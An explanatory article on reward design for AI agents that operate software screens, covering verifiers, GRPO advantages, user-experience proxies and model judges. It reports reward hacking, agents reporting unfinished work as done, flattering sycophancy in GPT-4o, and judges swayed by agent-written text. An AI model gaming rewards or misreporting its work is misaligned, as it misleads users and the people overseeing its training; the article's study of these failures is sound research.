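# Designing rewards for GUI agents: task completion, efficiency and user experience

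## How a reward trains an agent that operates a screen

A graphical user interface (GUI) agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI model that carries out a person's request by operating ordinary software through the windows, menus and buttons that people use. The request might be to fill in a form, correct a spreadsheet or buy something from a website. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to behave more as it did in its high-scoring attempts. Reward design is the choice of what that number measures. Training acts on the number alone, so if the designer values some quality but leaves it out of the reward, training does nothing to produce or protect it.

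### What the agent receives and what it does

Older automation tools followed scripts that named particular elements in a web page's code or fixed points on the screen, so a change of layout could break them. GUI agents instead work from how the screen looks. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, see the main advantage as the range of software that agents can use. Much business and industrial software has no programming interface, but an agent can in principle operate anything that a person can operate by sight.

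The agent receives the user's request and a screenshot, chooses an action, receives a new screenshot showing the result, and repeats. Some agents also receive a text description of the screen, such as the accessibility tree, a structured list of the controls on display. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks across desktop computers, phones and the web. It gave them only screenshots, because every platform can supply those, while accessibility trees may be incomplete or missing. The agents could click, type, scroll, drag, use keyboard shortcuts and touch gestures, wait, or end the attempt by declaring it done or failed. Each action counts as one step, as does a question to the user if the agent can ask one. Agents usually have a step limit. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports results under a limit of 100 steps on OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of desktop tasks, and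 *OS-Omni* allowed up to 300 steps for tasks on a single platform.

A screenshot shows only part of the computer's state, so the agent has to infer the rest, such as files, databases and settings. Hu and colleagues therefore describe the work as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making a series of decisions with incomplete information. In this model the agent chooses each action from the whole history of screens and actions, since the current screen may not show what it needs. The common failures that Shen and colleagues found included attempts in which everything on the screen looked right but the agent had not saved the result, or had saved it in the wrong format.

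The best agents score 98% on 52 office tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint using screenshots alone, according to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). On the longer and more varied tasks of OS-Omni, the best model averages 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. Three leading models outperform people on Linux, but every model trails people by more than 25 points on iOS and macOS.

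### Trajectories, rewards and verifiers

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: every screen the agent received and every action it took. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as

(s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

where each s is a screenshot, each a is an action and T is the number of steps. A reward is a number given to a trajectory, or to a single step within it, which training pushes the agent to increase.

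An outcome reward scores whether the agent achieved the user's goal by the end. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and score the answer 1 for yes or 0 for no. A process reward scores how well the agent acted along the way, whatever the result. Theirs comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model writes from the task alone, before it sees the attempt. Each criterion is worth a number of points, and the process reward is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that turned out to apply. An agent can earn full process credit and an outcome reward of 0 if, for example, it finds the right product but then meets a login wall and has no password.

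Other designers attach process rewards to individual steps, which gives the agent feedback on each one. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that one such system, GUI-Shepherd, raised the success rate on a set of phone tasks by 7.7 points. By contrast, in the standard set-up, as Hu and colleagues describe it, the agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 at every earlier step, and a trajectory may be 50 to 200 steps long. The final reward is then the only feedback on all of those steps, and it does not distinguish a click that opened the right menu from clicks that made no progress.

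The verifier is the program or model that decides whether a trajectory succeeded. *VeriCUA* (2026) distinguishes executable evaluators from model-based ones. An executable evaluator reads the state of the application or its server, such as an order in a shop's database, and someone has to write its checking logic for each task. A model-based evaluator is a language model that judges the recorded screens and actions. It can handle tasks for which nobody has written a check, but it can't verify any state that the recording doesn't show. Verifiers also make mistakes. When one accepts a failed trajectory as a success, which is called a false positive, it rewards the agent for failing.

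### From reward to advantage

Many developers of GUI agents use a training method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. The agent attempts the same task several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and training compares the attempts with one another. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the central formula. For attempt i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

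Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage means that the attempt scored above its group's average, so training makes the actions in that attempt more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model.

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75, so each success is 0.25 above the mean and the failure is 0.75 below it. The squares of these four distances add up to 0.75. Dividing by four gives 0.1875, and the square root of that, about 0.433, is the standard deviation. Each success has an advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about +0.58, and the failure has an advantage of −0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about −1.73. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures in GRPO depend on a convention. Some programs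 divide the sum of the squares by one less than the number of attempts, which here would give advantages of +0.5 and −1.5.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) describes a family of GUI agents trained on roughly 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks with GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. Every attempt in a group began in its own isolated copy of the same environment, with the same request, files, verifier and budget, so any difference in reward had to come from what the agent did. The verifier judged the finished work, and its verdict was the reward for the whole attempt. GRPO computed one advantage from that reward and applied it to every decision in the attempt, whether or not the decision was useful.

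Under the formula, an attempt's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Adding 5 to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group's outcomes. The NorthCUA Team therefore ran each candidate task at least five times beforehand and kept those with varied results.

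The other property is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If four attempts in eight succeed, each success has an advantage of +1. If only one in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65. This extra weight helps when the success is real, since the agent may have discovered how to do a hard task, but it is harmful when the verifier has mistaken a failure for a success.

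### Proxies and reward hacking

A designer cannot directly measure whether a user got what they wanted with an acceptable amount of time and trouble. The reward has to rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for that goal, such as a row in a database, a page on the screen, or a count of steps. Reward misspecification is the gap between what earns reward and what the designer wants. In a mock banking application that Shen and colleagues built for their tests, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. A verifier that only checked whether the transfer appeared among the account's transactions would have passed that attempt, even though the user would have paid twice.

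Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward by exploiting such a gap. Suppose a verifier accepts any trajectory whose last screenshot shows an order confirmation. The agent can reach such a page by buying the item, but also by opening the confirmation of last month's order, which takes fewer steps and has fewer chances of error. If the agent happens to open the old confirmation in one of eight attempts and the other seven fail, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the agent becomes more likely to do the same next time. The agent need not intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

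A misspecified reward can also do harm without reward hacking. If the agent already has a bad habit that doesn't affect the reward, training will not remove it.

Hu and colleagues consider GUI tasks unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because software leaves objective evidence, such as a confirmed database transaction, whereas the quality of writing is a matter of opinion. They also warn against assuming that rewards built on such evidence are complete or impossible to game. This warning is at least as important as their optimism, because a database record may prove that an order exists without providing evidence about anything else the user cared about.

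### Buying an ink cartridge

Suppose a user asks a GUI agent to "buy the black ink cartridge for my printer, under $40". The user's account lists two printers, and the shop has preselected a monthly subscription on the checkout page. The agent may take at most 25 steps. It makes four attempts.

In trajectory A the agent takes 8 steps. It correctly guesses which printer the user means and leaves the subscription ticked. In B it takes 12 steps, asks the user which printer, and unticks the subscription. In C it takes 20 steps. It unticks the subscription and asks which printer, but then asks four more questions that the user has already answered. In D the agent stops at step 5 and truthfully reports that it could not find the cartridge.

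The obvious verifier is a program that checks the account's list of orders for the right cartridge at a price under $40. In the worked example, it gives the rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0.

| Trajectory | Steps | Questions | Subscription | Cartridge in order list | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | left ticked | yes | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 12 | 1 | unticked | yes | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | 20 | 5 | unticked | yes | 1 | +0.58 |
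| D | 5 | 0 | no order | no | 0 | −1.73 |

The verifier is correct that the cartridge is in the order list after three of the four attempts. But A, B and C all receive the same reward, and few users would think them equally good, since A signed the user up for a monthly charge and C asked five questions where one would do. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that identical outcome rewards can hide differences between attempts. Under GRPO, training cannot use the differences that the rewards hide. If the group had contained only A, B and C, all three advantages would have been zero.

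With D in the group, training strengthens all three ways of succeeding, and which one comes to dominate depends largely on how common each was at the start. If six in ten successful attempts leave the box ticked, so do six in ten of the attempts that training reinforces.

In other attempts the agent would guess the wrong printer, buy a cartridge that does not fit, and score 0. Over many attempts, the check therefore favours asking which printer the user has, but only to the extent that guesses fail. The check provides no information about the subscription or the four needless questions, however many attempts the agent makes.

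Attempt D is harder to judge. The cartridge was available, since the other three attempts found it from the same starting point, but the agent gave up with 20 steps left. Under Rosset and colleagues' rubric, that would lower the process reward, because an agent is penalised for giving up after a single failed try, though not for obstacles outside its control, such as an out-of-stock item. Still, D's user knows the ink was not bought and can buy it themselves. An agent that had bought nothing and reported success would have left its user worse off, yet received the same 0 from the order-list check. This matters in practice because Artificial Analysis found that when leading models lose points on office work, they usually report the work as done anyway.

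A stricter outcome reward would fix part of this problem. Rosset and colleagues assume that users do not forgive unrequested extras, such as a warranty when they wanted only the product, and generally count such an attempt as a failure. If the same rule covers the subscription, the rewards become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages −1, +1, +1 and −1. Training now discourages A, but exactly as much as D, even though A leaves the user with a cartridge and a subscription to cancel and D leaves the user with neither. It also still reinforces B and C equally. Both order the same cartridge without a subscription, so inspecting the purchase cannot distinguish the attempt that took twelve steps and one question from the one that took twenty steps and five questions.

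## What users want from the agent and how it can be measured

To score attempt B above attempt C, a designer has to know what the user dislikes about C and find evidence of it that a program can measure. Needless questions are easy to count, but other annoyances leave little or no evidence, and behaviour that annoys one user may reassure another.

### What people wanted when a researcher played the agent

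*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists what matters to the people who use these agents. The researchers, from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, began with nine agents that companies and research teams announced in 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude computer use tool. They watched demonstrations and spent 30 minutes with each agent they could install. They then showed a draft list to eight designers, engineers and researchers and revised it based on their comments.

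The finished list has 21 items in four categories. The user's query covers how people word a request, whether they add to it while the agent works, and what the agent does when the wording is ambiguous. Explainability covers how much the agent shows of its actions, reasons, plans and progress. User control covers stopping the agent, taking over from it, going back a step, permitting important actions and recovering from errors. The last category, the user's mental model, covers what the user understands about what the agent can do, which applications and data it can reach, and what could go wrong.

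To check the list, the researchers ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Twenty participants typed requests into a chat window and watched a cursor carry them out on a holiday-rental site or in an online shop. They learned only at the end that a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. Some of the mistakes were deliberate. In the shop, the "agent" searched in a loop for a yellow iPad mini that was not available, and later chose the wrong warranty. Other tasks involved paying for a reservation or opening a chat with customer service.

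All 21 items came up, but how much people wanted each one depended on the situation. They wanted more of nearly everything when the risk was higher. They wanted to know in real time what the agent was doing, and to give permission before it did anything irreversible. One participant expected people to let a trusted agent pay for a pizza but to hesitate over larger sums. For routine steps, people mostly wanted the agent to proceed without checking with them.

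Unfamiliar software had a similar effect even when little was at stake. One participant said they would want the agent to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, even though an error would not be a disaster. People were happy to hand over the whole task on sites they knew well.

Participants' expectations also depended on their goal. When they had a specific goal, they expected to give one detailed instruction and hear back at the end. When they were exploring, for instance planning a trip to an unfamiliar country, they wanted the agent to suggest options and let them choose. Some objected to an agent that settles an ambiguity silently, because the user might never learn that there was another option. Participants were also more forgiving of mistakes when exploring.

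Participants wanted to be able to see the agent's actions but did not expect to watch them, since watching would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. One participant pointed out that an interrupt button is not enough for someone who isn't looking at the screen.

A reward that applies the same penalty to every pause or explanation will therefore be wrong some of the time, even for a single user. The penalty might suit a person when they reorder the same ink every few months, but not when they register the bus card.

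The study has limits that matter for reward design. All the participants worked for one large technology company, and 14 of the 20 were engineers. Because a person played the agent, participants did not experience a real agent's delays. Cheng and colleagues decline to say which items matter most, so a designer can use the list to check for omissions but not to set reward weights.

### Older users, and help compared with automation

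For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 and collected 249 requests they would make to a phone agent. About a fifth of the requests described a problem without saying what to do, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." Others referred to "this number" or "this page", which makes sense only to someone looking at the same screen.

None of the nine models tested completed more than half of the requests. This result somewhat overstates the difficulty, because 119 of the tasks used recordings, and an agent failed those if it departed from the paths that human demonstrators had taken. On the other 130 tasks, which ran in live applications, the best model completed 76%.

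A second experiment gives clearer evidence about wording. The researchers rewrote 100 of the requests as concise commands and kept the tasks, phones and checks the same. Successes rose from 37 to 61 for the agent AutoGLM and from 23 to 46 for the model Qwen3-VL-Flash. The researchers also examined 63 of AutoGLM's failures and attributed 57% to the agent misunderstanding the request or not recognising what it couldn't do, and 3% to misplaced taps and similar slips.

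An agent that needs well-formed commands leaves the user to compose them, and a success rate based on such commands does not measure that effort. Zhan and colleagues did not ask participants how satisfied they were. Their agents also could not ask what a person meant, so the experiment does not show how much a good question would have helped.

In *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, Hao, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared full automation with help that leaves the user in charge. They built a browser extension, DOMSTEER, that alters the page a person is working on. It can add an explanatory label, highlight a control or regroup a long menu. Twelve people worked on tasks in a charting tool and a neural-network demonstration, using DOMSTEER in one and a chat assistant in a side panel in the other. The researchers also gave the same eight tasks to an autonomous agent, ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, and repeated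 the set six times.

| Condition | Correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Person with DOMSTEER | 100% | 182 seconds |
| Person with chat assistant | 91.7% | 242 seconds |
| Autonomous agent | 79.2% | significantly faster than both |

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant between DOMSTEER and the agent, but not between DOMSTEER and the chat assistant. Rewarding speed would favour the agent, while rewarding correct answers would favour the person with help. The results don't show which option the participants would have preferred, because Hao and colleagues collected usability ratings only for the two assistants that people used themselves. Some people would accept a few more errors to avoid learning a charting tool. The agent's time also excludes any time its user would spend checking the answer.

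Automation does not always save time. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that an agent operating a computer was far slower than their own web searches. This result may differ from that of Hao and colleagues partly because they chose software their participants hardly knew, whereas most people already know how to search the web.

### Turning wishes into proxies

A training system cannot observe the user's state of mind, only the trajectory, its timing, anything the user typed or clicked, and sometimes the state of the software. The table gives one plausible proxy for each of six things that users care about.

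| What the user cares about | What a training system can observe | Proxy | What the proxy misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | The time of each screen and action | Seconds from request to final report | Whether the user sat waiting or did something else |
| Effort | Questions, replies, corrections and takeovers | Number of questions and user actions | The thought a question demands, and the work of wording the request and checking the result |
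| Control | Pause and stop commands, and what the agent did next | Share of stop commands that the agent obeys at once | Whether the user knew how to intervene and noticed in time |
| Predictability | The plan the agent announced and the actions it took | Share of actions that fit the plan | Whether the user read the plan and understood it |
| Privacy | Applications and files the agent opened, and data it entered | Number of personal details entered without need | Which details this user considers sensitive, and what the agent saw without entering it anywhere |
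| An accurate final report | The report and the final state of the software | Share of statements in the report that are true | Important facts that the report leaves out |

An agent can score well on several of these proxies without giving the user what they want. If the reward counts actions that fit the announced plan, the agent can announce a plan so vague that everything fits it. The plan "I will buy the cartridge" fits everything in attempt A, including the subscription. If the reward counts true statements in the final report, A can earn full marks with the sentence "I have ordered the black cartridge for your printer." A better check would start from the final state, list the changes that matter to the user, and verify that the report mentions each one.

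Counting the agent's questions gives the same weight to "Which printer?" and "Please review these twelve delivery options." A penalty based on the user's time and effort can distinguish them, but only if the designer has some estimate of how much effort each demands.

Improving one row of the table can also worsen another. The participants in *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy protection for web agents, all wanted control over their personal data, but exercising that control in detail took effort. Telling them about data use without giving them any control over it was worse than not telling them at all. Rewarding the agent for every privacy notice would therefore make users less comfortable if the notices came with no way to refuse. Their trust still depended most on whether the agent did the task well, which is a reason to reward comfort in addition to the task outcome, not instead of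 it.

### Ratings, and what happened to GPT-4o

A designer could ask users to rate the whole experience instead of choosing separate proxies. A rating can reflect annoyances that nobody thought to list, but it also reflects anything that pleases users at the moment of rating, including things that are bad for them.

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2025 with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, though the case involved a chatbot, not an agent operating software. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For an update that April, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal seemed sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

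The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal.

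OpenAI's tests before release also failed to catch the problem. Results on its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If a test uses the same signal as the reward, a model will tend to pass it by doing whatever the reward has encouraged, including the fault.

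*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a blog post by Willison, quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The same problem can arise with a GUI agent, because the user may rate the work before discovering what the agent did. In the ink-cartridge example, suppose the user rates each attempt out of 5 as soon as the agent reports back. A was quick and asked nothing, so it gets 5, while B gets 4, C gets 2 and D gets 1. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.58, which gives advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training therefore reinforces A most strongly, including the behaviour that led to the subscription. If the user instead rates the attempts after the first monthly charge arrives, A might fall to 1. The mean is then 2, and the advantages become −0.82, +1.63, 0 and −0.82.

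Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with simulated users in *PersonaCUABench*. For 74 web tasks, a language model played 44 different people, who made the requests in their own words, answered the agent's questions and rated the result from 1 to 5. Nine models served as the agent. The study included 800 failed attempts at tasks that should have changed something on a website. When the agent reported back, the simulated users believed that 56% of these attempts had succeeded, compared with 27% once they could see what had changed on the site.

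Li and colleagues looked at 205 failures on tasks that the same model had completed when given the original wording. The average rating was higher when the agent's final reply misreported the outcome (3.47) than when the reply was accurate (3.13). The comparison doesn't prove that misreporting caused the difference, but a reward built on those ratings would have favored the misleading replies.

Asking for the rating after the user has checked the result would help with the subscription, but in Li and colleagues' set-up it introduced another error. In 138 attempts, the agent correctly stopped before the final step because the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review. Ratings for these attempts averaged 3.69 when the agent reported back and 1.86 after the check. The simulated user still had the original task description, which called for the final step, and marked the agent down for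 leaving it out. A real person would be more likely to remember having asked for a draft, so the simulation may be the main cause of this error. Designers who use later ratings should still make sure that the rater judges the agent against what the user asked for.

Ratings contain information that completion checks lack. Among attempts that met every requirement of the task, and so had the same completion score, 84% received the top rating when the agent was given the original instruction, but only 63% did when a simulated person made the request in their own words.

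### Takeovers, undos and abandoned tasks

Users' behaviour is harder to sway with flattery than their opinions, and recording it takes none of their time. When a user takes over from the agent, undoes one of its actions or abandons a task, this suggests that something went wrong, but it is hard to work out what.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks alongside an agent, which they could pause or take over from at any time. Many takeovers corrected an error or got the agent out of a loop. In other cases, the user had not stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and only realised it mattered when they saw the agent choose. People also stepped in to deal with awkward menus, or as a precaution before the agent had done anything wrong. A reward that subtracts a point for every takeover would penalise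 the agent equally in all these cases.

The absence of takeovers is ambiguous too. Huq and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups. Hands-off users rarely intervened, while hands-on users intervened often and passed control back and forth. Collaborative users made brief corrections and returned control, and takeover users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves. An uninterrupted attempt is therefore weaker evidence of satisfaction from a hands-off user than from a hands-on one. The study had only 20 participants, so these exact groups may not apply more widely, but individuals differed enough to make a raw count of takeovers misleading.

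Undos and abandoned tasks raise the same problem. A person may undo a correct action after changing their mind, or abandon a task because the agent has already shown them what they needed. In attempt A, a user who does not notice the subscription does nothing. They react a month later, probably by cancelling, and no training system will connect that with the original attempt.

These records are still useful for predicting what a user will do. Huq and colleagues trained models on them to anticipate when a person would step in, and added the models to live agents, which users rated 36.8% more useful. A designer can predict takeovers without deciding whether the agent was at fault, but would have to decide that to score the agent by them.

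The coding-software company Cursor trains its coding model with a reward based on how programmers respond to the model's edits while doing their own work in its product. The gains over the previous version were modest: edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

The same training also produced reward hacking. According to AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026), the reward penalised unwanted edits, and the model learned to avoid the penalty by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and adjusted the reward. A GUI agent penalised when users undo its actions would have the same incentive. Attempt C, with its five questions, carries little risk of an undo, and Attempt D carries none because the agent bought nothing.

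### Simulated users and model judges

Real users are slow and can't sit through thousands of training attempts, so designers often use a language model to provide feedback instead. The model can act as a simulated user, who takes part in the conversation and then rates it, or as a judge, who only reads the record.

Li and colleagues compared the ratings of a simulated user and an outside judge with those of two human annotators, who rated 990 attempts. The annotators gave the same rating as the simulated user only about 37% of the time, but they were within one point in nearly 80% of cases. They agreed more often with the outside judge, with one annotator giving the same rating in 49% of cases and the other in 58%.

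The judge's ratings were nevertheless worse than the simulated user's at telling success from failure. A standard measure of this, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt is rated higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would score 0.5. On tasks that change a website, the outside judge scored 0.56, while the simulated user scored 0.62 when the agent reported back and 0.76 after checking the site. The judge's score is not as poor as it looks, because some of the apparent failures were stops that the user had asked for, which a good judge of service should rate highly. Even so, a rating that resembles a human's may be a weak indicator of whether the work was done. The annotators were also reading about somebody else's task, so their opinion is a stand-in for the user's.

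Simulated users differ from people in ways that could affect what an agent learns. In an experiment described by Li and colleagues, 451 people replaced the simulated customers in an existing test. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. An agent that trains with such users gets little practice with requests like "The sound is too low", and a polite simulated user may tolerate a fifth question that would make a real one give up. Simulated users are more useful for enforcing a specific preference, such as a limit on questions, than for expressing general satisfaction, which they have to invent.

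### Comforts that no current reward captures

Some of what users value depends on the interface rather than the agent's actions. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, showed 37 people recorded runs of an agent through two interfaces, a conversation and a display called TaskVM. TaskVM showed what the user wanted to change, what had to stay as it was, and what the applications currently showed. It also marked which actions the user could reverse. The results of the runs were the same in both interfaces, but participants reported more trust and a greater sense of control over recovery with TaskVM.

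A reward calculated from the agent's clicks and their results would give both versions the same score. More training on that reward could not have produced the difference between them, because it came from the interface. Users value being confident that they can undo a mistake, even if they never need to, but the log does not record this confidence.

It is also hard to measure whether users feel free to stop watching the agent. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to do other things while it worked, but a user who does so calmly may leave the same records as one who keeps checking for trouble. Existing rewards also don't measure users' unease about what the agent has seen on the screen, or whether users accurately understand what the agent cannot do.

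That last point is especially difficult to score because a user can be mistaken and still feel comfortable. In Hao and colleagues' study, some people accepted a wrong answer from the chat assistant because it came with a long and plausible explanation. They would have had no reason to give it a bad rating, take over or undo anything. To find out whether users' confidence is justified, evaluators have to ask them what they believe happened, as well as how they feel, and compare their answers with what did happen.

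## Judging whether the task was completed

Most rewards for GUI agents start with whether the agent completed the task. Every attempt in a training run has to be judged, often tens of thousands in total, and users' impressions are too unreliable for this. Designers instead use a script that checks the final state of the software, a model that judges the recorded attempt, or a model that also opens the software to look for evidence.

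Two error rates describe how well any of these verifiers works. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects. Making a verifier stricter usually lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

### Scripts that check the final state

The order-list check in the ink-cartridge example is a script. Scripts take little compute to run and give the same answer every time, and an agent's confident final report does not affect the result. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduced the work of writing a script for every task by having AI coding agents do it. Their dataset contains 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation websites. They built the websites because a trainer cannot reset a real one after each attempt.

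For each task, one coding agent prepares two virtual machines, one in the task's starting state and the other in the state that a successful attempt should produce. A separate coding agent writes the reward script. It can read the request and inspect both machines, but it cannot see the code that set them up. Wang and colleagues separated the jobs because an agent that does both tends to write a script that re-checks the steps it took to set up the machines. For example, if the agent named a spreadsheet "report-final" during setup, its script might require that name even though the user never mentioned one.

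The system accepts a task only if both set-up programs run without errors, the script gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished state, and a scan of the script finds none of six known faults. In three of these, the script skips a check by marking a condition as verified without testing it, awarding points for a placeholder value, or having a comment such as "assume X is correct" where the test should be. A script may also return a fixed score without looking at the software, run outside programs whose output is easy to fake, or award points because a file exists without reading it, which would reward an agent for saving an empty file. When the scan finds a fault, the second coding agent has to rewrite the script.

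Real attempts end in many states besides the two that the coding agents prepared, so Wang and colleagues filtered the tasks again. A panel of language models rejected about 3,100 tasks, mainly for faulty set-ups or scripts and unclear requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the rest, and the researchers removed another 1,278 that it could not solve or that were trivial for it. During these attempts, a separate model judged the final screenshot. Scripts that repeatedly disagreed with its judgment went back for revision. A script might check the values in a chart but not whether the axes have labels.

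These scripts can also give partial credit. In the simplest version, the reward is the fraction of checks passed. Suppose the script for the ink cartridge checks that there is a new order, that it contains the right cartridge, that the price is under $40, and that there is no new subscription. Attempts B and C pass all four checks and score 1. A fails the subscription check and scores 0.75. D bought nothing and left the account as it was, but it scores 0.25 because it passes the subscription check. This script breaks the rule that the starting state must score 0, so the designer has to count the subscription check only when there is a new order, which reduces D's score to 0.

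With rewards of 0.75, 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are about +0.15, +0.76, +0.76 and −1.68. Training still slightly reinforces A, including the unwanted subscription, because D lowers the group's average below 0.75. In a group of only A, B and C, A's advantage would be −1.41. Partial credit is useful on long tasks, where complete successes are rare, but it can reinforce an attempt with a serious fault if that attempt scores above the group's average.

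Scripts of this kind produce better agents. Training on Wang and colleagues' tasks raised one model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. But the researchers warn that a script that checks only the final state cannot distinguish a clean edit from one in which the agent destroyed the document and rebuilt it.

Scripts also reject good work when a task has several valid solutions but the script allows only one. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the scripts in OSWorld-Verified with human evaluation on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the paper's own verifier had accepted. The scripts classed 21% of these attempts as failures, while people classed 6% as failures.

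### Models that judge the recording

*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) tested model judges against human labels on 272 attempts at desktop tasks and 346 individual steps. Annotators counted an attempt as a success only if the final state matched the request and the agent had caused no unwanted change that would need correcting. Harmless extra clicks did not count against it. For the individual steps, annotators chose actions that clearly helped or hurt the attempt, including bad steps in successful attempts and good steps in failed ones.

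General vision-language models made better judges than models specialised in operating computers. Among 53 mistakes examined, the most common causes were faulty reasoning (35.8%) and misreading the screen (30.2%). Requiring several combinations of model and prompt to agree made the verdicts more reliable. This combined judge was right about 89.8% of the attempts it accepted and 93.3% of those it rejected. For individual steps, the figures were 81.7% and 85.1%.

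*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 1,019 attempts on websites, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. Some attempts were 100 steps long, whereas those in *CUARewardBench* had fewer than 25. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. Of the 27 models tested as judges, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. On 284 especially hard attempts, many of which had divided the annotators, it scored 69.7% and the average judge scored 52%. About 70% of the hard attempts were failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have been about as accurate as the best model.

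The judges wrongly accepted about three failures for every success they wrongly rejected. Typically, they accepted a failure because the agent had declared the unfinished task complete.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues changed what the judges received. Removing the agent's written reasoning and its list of actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Varying which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge on the same recording did. The judges relied heavily on text that the agent had produced, which an agent can learn to exploit during training. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points, so a designer worried about persuasive agents can hide the reasoning from the judge with little loss of accuracy.

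Voting helps little unless the designer can discard some attempts. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make mistakes on the same attempts. A majority vote gives a verdict on every attempt, while requiring agreement lets the designer leave out the doubtful ones. Sun and colleagues kept the attempts with near-unanimous verdicts, about 85% of the total, and used them to train a small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B. Training raised the share of failures it caught from 59.9% to 86.0%. They estimate that a modest training run of 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

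The same study tested whether judges could tell a good success from a poor one. People had rated 440 successful attempts for wasted steps and for how well the agent's actions matched the user's intent. The best judge, GPT-5.5, scored only 63.5% on these ratings when each level counted equally. The judges gave almost every attempt top marks for intent. A designer who wants attempt B to score above attempt C therefore can't rely on finer grades from the judge.

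### Showing the judge what success looks like

Judging an attempt is easier with a finished example to compare it with. *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides one for each phone task, made from the last screenshot of a successful attempt. A model uses the accessibility tree to number the elements on the screen, then picks the ones that show the task is done, which the paper calls anchors. The system draws boxes around these anchors. During training, the judge receives the marked screenshot, the agent's current screen and its past actions, and returns 1 if the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise.

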